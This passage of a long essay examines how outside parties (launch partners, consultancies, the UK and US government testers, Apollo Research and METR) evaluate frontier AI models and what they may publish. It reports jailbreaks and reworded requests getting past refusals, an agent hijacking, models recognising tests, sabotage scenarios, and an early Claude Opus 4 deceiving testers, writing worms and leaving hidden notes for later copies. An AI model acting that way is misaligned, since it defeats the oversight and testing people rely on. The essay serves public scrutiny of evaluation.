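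According to YouTube Summaries, Browne has also said that he was an early investor in Cursor, and he makes his own coding program that works with OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether he mentioned the investment when he reviewed GPT-5. The investment would have given him a reason to want Cursor, which sold access to GPT-5, to succeed, but no obvious reason to prefer GPT-5 to the other models Cursor offered.

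Cursor's part in the launch was more plainly advertising. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, joined the presentation to talk about GPT-5's skill at coding and showed it completing tasks in Cursor's program. Meyer complains that nobody tested whether the code GPT-5 wrote was any good. Cursor seems to have published no later reassessment like Browne's. It may have remained satisfied, or it may have had nothing to gain by reopening the subject, since much of its hundreds of millions of dollars in annual revenue came from reselling other companies' models.

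Much of the public anger was about things that neither Cursor nor the five developers could have noticed. OpenAI had removed older models from ChatGPT without warning, and Platformer describes people who felt they had lost a companion. One wrote in a popular Reddit post that the older GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI soon promised to bring GPT-4o back and raised the usage limits for GPT-5's slower reasoning mode. A programmer who spends two hours testing the code a new model writes will not discover that people will miss the old one. OpenAI mostly invited people who would try the model on programming, and they reported on that, so the gap between their reviews and the public reaction is poor evidence that OpenAI bought their praise.

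### The terms of Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview raised a harder problem because ordinary users could not check what the partners said about it. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

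Several partners had a commercial interest in the model's reputation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against hackers, so they may gain customers if the public believes AI has made hacking much easier. But JPMorganChase mainly needs its own systems to be secure, so it is a better judge of whether the model helps.

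At first the partners could say little about what they found. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had made them sign confidentiality agreements, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, complained to Anthropic in writing that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent dangers of this kind.

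Anthropic disputed part of this description. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes a spokesperson as saying that there was never a specific Glasswing NDA, and that confidentiality protections were "something partners asked for at the outset". This is plausible, since a bank that finds a hole in its own systems will not want Anthropic or other partners to talk about it. But it doesn't explain why a partner that found a flaw in somebody else's software should not have been free to warn them.

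In May 2026 Anthropic changed its terms for sharing findings. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists whom partners may now tell: security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Partners must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which means giving those responsible for the software reasonable time to fix it and leaving out details that would help an attacker. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic had started telling partners about the new terms the week before.

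These norms suit the problem much better than a general duty of confidentiality because they allow a delay where publicity would be dangerous but still require a warning to the people who can act. It is not known whether the earlier terms ever stopped a partner from giving such a warning. If they did, the result would have been close to concealment, even though the fault was in someone else's software and not in Anthropic's model.

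The new terms let partners publicise flaws they find in software by using Mythos Preview. ITPro misleadingly wrote that partners could now publicise "any flaws spotted in the AI model". The reports about the terms don't make clear whether a partner may publish evidence that the model itself misbehaves.

### What two organisations reported about Mythos Preview

At least one partner did publish criticism of the model. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) came out on 18 May, the day the press reported the new terms.

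Mythos Preview impressed Cloudflare, whose security staff found that it could combine several minor weaknesses into one serious attack. Earlier models could often spot the same weaknesses but only described them. Mythos Preview also wrote a program to trigger a suspected flaw, ran it, and tried again if it failed, so many of its findings came with proof.

The faults Cloudflare reported are more informative. Anthropic had given partners a version of the model without the additional safeguards that its public models have, but the model still refused some requests on its own, and did so inconsistently. In one case it declined to look for weaknesses in a project, then agreed after Cloudflare made an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another it found and confirmed several serious flaws but refused to write an attack to demonstrate them, then gave a different answer when someone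 reworded the request. Cloudflare concluded that the model's own refusals were not a complete safety barrier, and that any model this capable would need extra safeguards before general release.

Cloudflare also complained that AI models report too many flaws, and will report some even when the code has none. Mythos Preview was better about this than earlier models. To reduce false alarms, Cloudflare had a second AI agent try to disprove each finding and did not let it report flaws of its own. When Cloudflare let the model write repairs, a few fixed the original flaw but quietly broke something else.

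A company learns about such problems by using a model on its own systems for weeks. A test that counts the flaws a model finds will not show that a repair has damaged another part of the program, because nobody depends on the test program. However, Cloudflare gives no figures for the refusals, false alarms or bad repairs, so readers can't tell how common they were.

The criticism was also fairly safe for Cloudflare to publish. It supported Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, and the warning about attackers helped Cloudflare's business. Cloudflare ends the post by telling readers that its products apply the principles it recommends. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but the post doesn't show what a partner would do if it found something that damaged both Anthropic and itself.

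The lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, gave a harsher verdict. He had signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview but never received it, and someone else ran the model on curl's code and sent a report. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also described, with very few mistakes, about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities. The lead developer concluded publicly that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, though he thought that AI tools in general were far better than older tools at finding flaws.

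He had less to lose than most partners, since curl is free and does not depend on Claude. But his conclusion was broader than his evidence. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. He also reported on only one, unusually well-tested program, and five findings are far too few to estimate how often the model is wrong. Cloudflare's code had probably been checked less thoroughly than curl's, and its staff spent weeks building a system around the model. Mythos Preview could therefore be a large advance for Cloudflare and a small one for curl, and it was useful to have both accounts in public.

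Neither organisation is known to have left a programme in protest. The artists who leaked access to Sora did give up their own access, but not over a fault in the model. No business seems to have withdrawn from a preview and publicly said that the model was too unreliable or unsafe to use. Some may have withdrawn quietly, since a company that is unhappy with a preview can decline to build on the model without its customers knowing that it tried.

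### Accenture as customer and evaluator

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a closer relationship with Anthropic than any of these partners, because Anthropic is also paying it to evaluate Claude. Before the evaluation work, in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this "our largest ever deployment", according to TechInformed.

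Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced a second role for Accenture, which would place evaluators inside Anthropic to red-team models, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intends) and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

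Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would itself pay for the work but said the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, though neither source of funding existed yet.

Changing who pays for evaluations would solve only part of the problem. Even if a government paid for all of them, Accenture would still sell services built on Claude. A damaging report could worry clients to whom Accenture had recommended the model and make its investment in training 30,000 people look unwise.

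On the same day as the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out conditions that Accenture does not meet in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter does not name the firm. One condition is that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they evaluate. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and people who work at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which do similar work to Accenture's and might benefit if developers could not hire large consultancies. They signed in a personal capacity, and the condition is sensible regardless of who benefits.

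In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio. It also set its own standard for evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it meets this standard. It has many other clients, and it had announced a similar deal with OpenAI eight days before its 2025 deal with Anthropic. Losing Anthropic's business would hurt Accenture much less than losing access to models would hurt a small non-profit that only evaluates them.

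The two standards give different results for Accenture because Anthropic's is whether the evaluator could survive without the developer, while the forum's is whether the evaluator would lose money by criticising the developer. The forum's is the better test of willingness to speak, since a large firm can survive the loss of a contract and still prefer to keep it, particularly if the managers who would approve an unfavourable report are also responsible for sales.

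In return, Accenture offers its experience of how AI is used in practice at many companies, which Anthropic gives as a reason for choosing it. Faculty's evaluators may learn from Accenture's consultants about failures that would never appear in a laboratory, such as a model that behaves well in tests but mishandles a client's accounts. Accenture also needs to protect its reputation with clients who use other developers' models and would not forgive it for hiding a serious fault.

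Strictly separating Faculty's evaluators from the Accenture staff who sell Claude would reduce the conflict, and so would publicly giving the evaluators the right to report without approval from either company's sales managers. Neither company seems to have announced such arrangements. Anthropic has said that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that embedded evaluators can report incidents and help the public understand AI's benefits and risks. But it is unclear whether Accenture could publish a finding that Anthropic disliked.

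## Government testers in Britain and the United States

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States, so neither can lose a contract by reporting bad news. Accenture, by contrast, earns money from the company whose models it evaluates. Both government testers still depend on developers for access, and both answer to politicians who may have reasons to keep a result quiet.

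### Agreements and access

Britain founded the UK AI Security Institute in 2023. Its stated mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...", which makes officials its main audience. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It relies on developers' cooperation, and no British law appears to require them to submit a model.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after a 2023 executive order by President Biden (NIST, 2024). It is part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

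By the time CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had also changed to "reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, but the announcement doesn't name the models or give any results. Hardly anyone else outside a company sees an unreleased model, so almost no one else can check CAISI's results by testing it themselves.

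Testing is still voluntary in law. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register printed, directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could offer the government their most capable models. The government would get each model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", subject to nondisclosure requirements. This part of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or clearance. The order also sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as advanced enough. The agencies are to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention sharing them with the public.

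In practice, a developer may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test. The Center for AI Safety points out that the government has tried several times to restrict access to advanced models on national security grounds, once by designating a supply chain risk and later through export controls. A company that declines may reasonably worry about how the government will treat its next release.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how voluntary the framework is, because the White House has kept it secret. Officials described it to the big AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration then declined to produce the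 key ones, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

In September, Trump also signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it too is voluntary. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Since the companies will choose and pay these auditors, the auditors' position will be closer to Accenture's than to CAISI's.

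### What the institutes have published about named models

The two institutes published a good deal at first. In November and December 2024 they issued joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Each report named the model, compared it with named rivals and gave results in biology, hacking and software development. In the Sonnet tests, publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the model's built-in safeguards, and the institutes published this even though Anthropic had given them access voluntarily.

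Britain's largest publication since then, the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, is less specific. It covers two years of tests but presents "aggregated results", according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, and protection varied from company to company, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. These findings are useful to a minister, but a hospital choosing between two companies' models can't learn from aggregated results which one is easier to break.

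The British institute still publishes results for individual models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave separate figures for three Claude models and GPT-5, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5 tested before its release. The institute also reported in August that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions towards real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Other results reach the public only through developers. OpenAI, for example, included the institute's figures for cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in the model's system card. It is unclear whether developers can veto what the institute publishes about them.

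### American and Chinese models

CAISI has been much more willing to publish on Chinese models. In autumn 2025 it released an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). As a group, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American ones. GPT-5 mini matched the results of the best DeepSeek model at 35 per cent lower cost.

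These measurements may all be fair, but the government also used them to advertise American AI. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates". The American models were named, but as the standard that DeepSeek fell short of.

In 2025 researchers at CAISI found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its users, and reported them to the company. OpenAI's engineers at first considered them "useless" to an attacker. The researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent about half the time, according to CyberScoop. An attacker could have used this to impersonate the user on other sites. CAISI was right to go to the company first, but the public learned of the flaw from OpenAI's own account, published when OpenAI chose.

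Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needs no agreement with the company and reveals nothing confidential by reporting on them. American developers give CAISI unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, and would probably stop if it published everything it saw. This doesn't explain why CAISI has not published equally thorough reports on the faults of American models after their release. It could test those models through the public product, as it must have done for its comparison with DeepSeek.

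### The red-teaming study that NIST did not publish

In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The non-profit Humane Intelligence helped run the exercise, which was part of a NIST programme for assessing AI risks. NIST never published the results.

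A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group's report on the vulnerabilities and exploits had not come out. "It was January 2025… draw your own conclusions," the participant added. Trump took office that month, and the obvious conclusion is that NIST did not want to begin the new administration with a report associated with Biden's AI policy. Wired broke the story in August 2025, and The Decoder's summary also lists politics as the reported reason.

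The evidence for that motive is fairly thin. It consists of press reports and suggestive timing, and no order to suppress the study has come to light. NIST also did not abandon the whole programme. In November 2025 it published a report on a related pilot, in which five organisations had submitted seven AI applications for testing. But the government's role in the Arlington exercise remained oddly sensitive. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper about the exercises, names NIST as the organiser of the pilot but credits the Arlington event only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The paper appeared two months after the press had identified NIST as that partner.

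NIST may have had a good reason to keep the methods private until developers had dealt with them, but it could still have published how many methods there were, what kinds of fault they exposed and how often they worked. In this case the government kept the findings of its own study from the public, and the developers do not seem to have been responsible.

### Who decides what CAISI publishes

By 2026 political control was more overt. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A short pause would have been sensible, because the order was about to make some hacking tests classified and someone had to decide what was still safe to publish. But the government finished its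 framework in August, and CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Politicians from both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for CAISI to resume publishing its research, which he argued helps American developers compete. According to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he addressed his letter to two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, and only copied Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI. Budd evidently thought the decision lay with the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the same two men.

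In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, asked the Commerce Department about press reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements. He also complained that CAISI would not publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. The pause has therefore not protected only American companies. Some findings on Chinese models still became public through Khanna's letter, which quotes a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI and the British institute found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking.

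CAISI is in a weak position to resist. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor left after a few months. ABC News reports that the successor resigned, while the reports Khanna cites say the White House forced him out. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Some people think moving closer to the White House could bring CAISI more money and influence. They may be right, but it would also make it harder for CAISI to publish a result the president disliked.

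### What the public gains from state testers

Security clearance gives government testers an advantage that METR or Apollo Research would find hard to match. They can compare a model's answer about a weapon with classified knowledge of how such weapons work, which helps them recognise a dangerous answer that a civilian biologist might miss. But the comparison may itself be classified, so the testers may not be free to describe the failure they found.

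Telling the government is still very useful because it can act, as it did when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that shares an unreleased model with CAISI will find it harder to hide the model's hacking ability from the people responsible for national defence, even if CAISI never publishes its findings. Government testing offers much less protection against ordinary faults. Accountants would care if a model concealed its bookkeeping mistakes, but an agency that mainly tests for hacking and weapons may never look for this, and would have little reason to announce it.

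The British institute is currently the better public witness. It has more money, it still names models, and the companies it tests are mostly foreign, so an embarrassing result hurts national pride less. Its main weakness is that it depends on developers for access. A developer that disliked a report could give the institute less time with the next model, or withhold the model's written reasoning. OpenAI did not give the institute GPT-5's full reasoning for the 2026 case study, whereas Anthropic provided it for all three Claude models. Nothing suggests that OpenAI withheld it as punishment, but this affected what the testers could find out.

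### Models that recognise a test

The case study also discusses evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Neither public funding nor a better contract can solve this problem. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with a real user, and an honest tester will then report that nothing is wrong.

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. A second AI model played the user and invented the results of any program the tested model ran. In a typical scenario, the tested model was asked to help make another model less inclined to preserve itself, or to help change its own successor. An automatic grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. However, the pre-release Opus 4.5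 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help and openly gave their reasons.

The testers then measured how often the models recognised that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, mentioned the possibility in 36.3 per cent of cases, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test, because it may have raised the possibility only in reasoning that the testers could not read.

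In another experiment, which left out GPT-5, the institute showed each Claude model a transcript of a real coding session by its own staff and one of a simulation of similar work, then asked which came from a test. The best model chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily, often because the situation was so sensitive. Asking a model to retrain its own replacement would still be unusual, even if better simulation made the surroundings convincing.

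In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The figure in the case study was 17 per cent, but the tests may have differed, so the increase does not reliably measure how much the models changed.

A simplified calculation shows how testers could miss misbehaviour in a model that suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs. Suppose that the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 2 per cent of the time when it doesn't. In 1,000 runs, it would be unsuspecting in only 40, and the testers' chance of seeing no misbehaviour would be 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the model suspected a test in only 17 per cent of runs, they would be practically certain to see it misbehave at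 least once.

The position is probably less bleak, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Souly and colleagues saw models mention that a scenario might be a test and then carry on as if it were real. If a model is equally suspicious of similar requests from real users, its behaviour in the test may still be a fair guide to how it treats them. But a model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting the mentions may understate the problem.

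The same difficulty affects METR, Apollo Research and a company's own staff whenever they invent a scenario. It affects early-access partners much less, because they give the model real work. Cloudflare's code and the Indian users' conversations with Bing were real, so a model that judged them to be real would have been correct. But few customers will ever give a model the rare, high-stakes jobs that most worry the British institute, and giving it one just as a test would be reckless.

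## Outside reviews of Anthropic's models and risk reports

Apollo Research also has to invent the situations in which it tests models. In spring 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in some of them, and the results were so bad that it advised Anthropic not to use that version with customers or inside the company. Anthropic itself made the advice public, in the system card it published when it released the finished model that May.

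### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo's scenarios gave the model a goal and a situation in which deceiving people would help it succeed. The early version deceived people more readily than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and often kept up the lie when questioned. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in the real world.

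Anthropic wrote that its own tests of the early version had found similar problems. It attributed much of the trouble to the model being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of examples meant to prevent this when training the early versions. It judged the finished model much safer after further training. It also objected that most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, which few customers would do.

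This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic had no formal evaluation from Apollo of the finished model, so readers had to rely on the company's claim that the repairs had worked.

Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing the advice. It seems to have had no duty to do so, and it is unpleasant for a company to report on launch day that outside experts advised against release. Publishing was easier because Anthropic could describe the fault and the repair in the same document, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4's early answers. It would be much harder for a developer if an assessor still objected to the final version at launch, and no developer seems to have published advice of that kind.

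### METR reads the unredacted text

Five months after the launch, another outside group, METR, examined the evidence about the finished Opus 4 by reviewing Anthropic's risk report at the company's request. In a risk report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is low. This one covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly spoil safety research or hide a weakness in the company's code for a future model to use.

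METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on 28 October. Anthropic had given METR the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, and samples of data from the tests behind the Claude 4 system card. METR also interviewed key employees. It asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that Anthropic had seen in early versions of the model, what the company had done about it, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the evidence behind it. METR was checking Anthropic's argument and did not repeat Apollo's tests on the finished model.

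Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found that Anthropic had removed fairly small amounts of technical detail, mostly about how the company filters data and trains models, and had marked each redaction in the public text. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance.

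Anthropic had removed the information that ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4. Some of METR's confidence rested on this information, so the one improvement it asked for was that Anthropic at least summarise it. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4.

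This goes a long way towards solving the problem that the public can't tell justified secrecy from self-serving secrecy, because someone who has read both versions can. The public then has to trust only that reader's judgement and honesty, which is easier when the reader takes no money from the company.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so any plan for sabotage would probably show up in what it wrote. METR pointed out that a model with bad habits might act on them "instinctively", without writing anything suspicious. METR thought this was unlikely to make Opus 4 dangerous, because the model wasn't capable enough.

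An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, but the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic fixed faults that METR had pointed out. The fixes improved the risk report, but readers never saw some of the mistakes Anthropic had been ready to publish.

### Right answer, inadequate evidence

METR handled this better in 2026. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it published separate reviews of the original and a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first. It again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, because the model might recognise them as tests and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR had seen. METR was more confident in its conclusion because customers had already been using the model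 for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence, but it exists only after release, so a review that relies on it comes too late to stop a bad launch.

The sharpest criticism came from METR on 8 May. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development (R&D). Its evidence included a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that people are poor at judging such things anyway. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. That possibility turned out to be the main issue by the autumn.

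METR wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed anyway, partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and partly because nobody had publicly reported using the model to automate a whole field of research.

METR publicly said that Anthropic had argued badly and miscounted its own survey, even though it depended on Anthropic for access. This is fairly strong evidence of METR's independence. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time. A company can tolerate a reviewer who criticizes its reasoning but accepts its conclusion, and these reviews don't show how Anthropic would have treated one who told the public that its models were dangerous.

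METR also scrutinized secrecy less in May than it had the previous October. The February report contained no redactions, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had left out of the text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not consider whether leaving them out was appropriate. A company can withhold information by omitting it instead of redacting it, so a reviewer who checks only the redactions can miss a good deal.

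### Who could stop publication

While reviewing Anthropic's reports, METR tried a different procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR non-public information for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could reveal. METR then wrote the joint public report, which the companies had no right to approve. As a courtesy, METR showed them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response to their comments.

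METR acknowledged weaknesses in the project. A company could leave at any point before it approved any of its information for release, and METR would not mention that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company disliked its private report and left. METR disclosed redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve its relationships with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it considered both hard to defend and of little relevance to the main question.

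METR would probably not have got four rivals to take part without these concessions, because a company that can leave quietly risks little by joining. But the concessions also mean that the public can't infer anything from a company's absence from the report.

On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic still had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. After hearing from the company, they made small changes to the wording and improved a method, but changed none of their conclusions. The review was light, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, and METR had agreed to it before the company offered better terms.

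Anthropic announced those terms in mid-October. Six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. The company could require narrow redactions to their reports, but could not veto them. Its other evaluators, such as Accenture, would get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners, the officials that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is apt for access, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

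### The assessment of November 2026

The first results came out on 5 November, from work that began two months before the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at whether AI was helping Anthropic build better AI faster. If it is, each model may help produce its successor sooner, and outsiders will have less time to examine each one.

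According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. Their time was equivalent to two and a half people working full-time over that period, or about half a year of work for one person. They interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment.

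*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had better access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. It did not ask to try these models itself, and Anthropic did not offer. Its evidence about them therefore came from Anthropic's records and staff, and METR might have missed an error in the records.

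METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear description and a gradable answer. Not everyone on the team agreed, and the team would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR fitted a trend to the scores of successive models and found that since October 2025 they had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and many of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

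METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, which would affect how they score on the index.

An assessor who had tested only released models would have missed important evidence about the faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could attribute that progress to a single jump with Claude Mythos, but that this explanation is much harder to maintain with the internal models on the graph. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He adds that including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

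METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. One employee said that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave this little weight, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a computer to run it.

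METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that computing power also matters for experiments, and that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more of it. He uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

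labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The pace doubles only if the computing power for experiments doubles too, and Tadepalli calculates that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Outsiders can debate this publicly, but they can't settle it without Anthropic's internal figures.

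### What readers could not see

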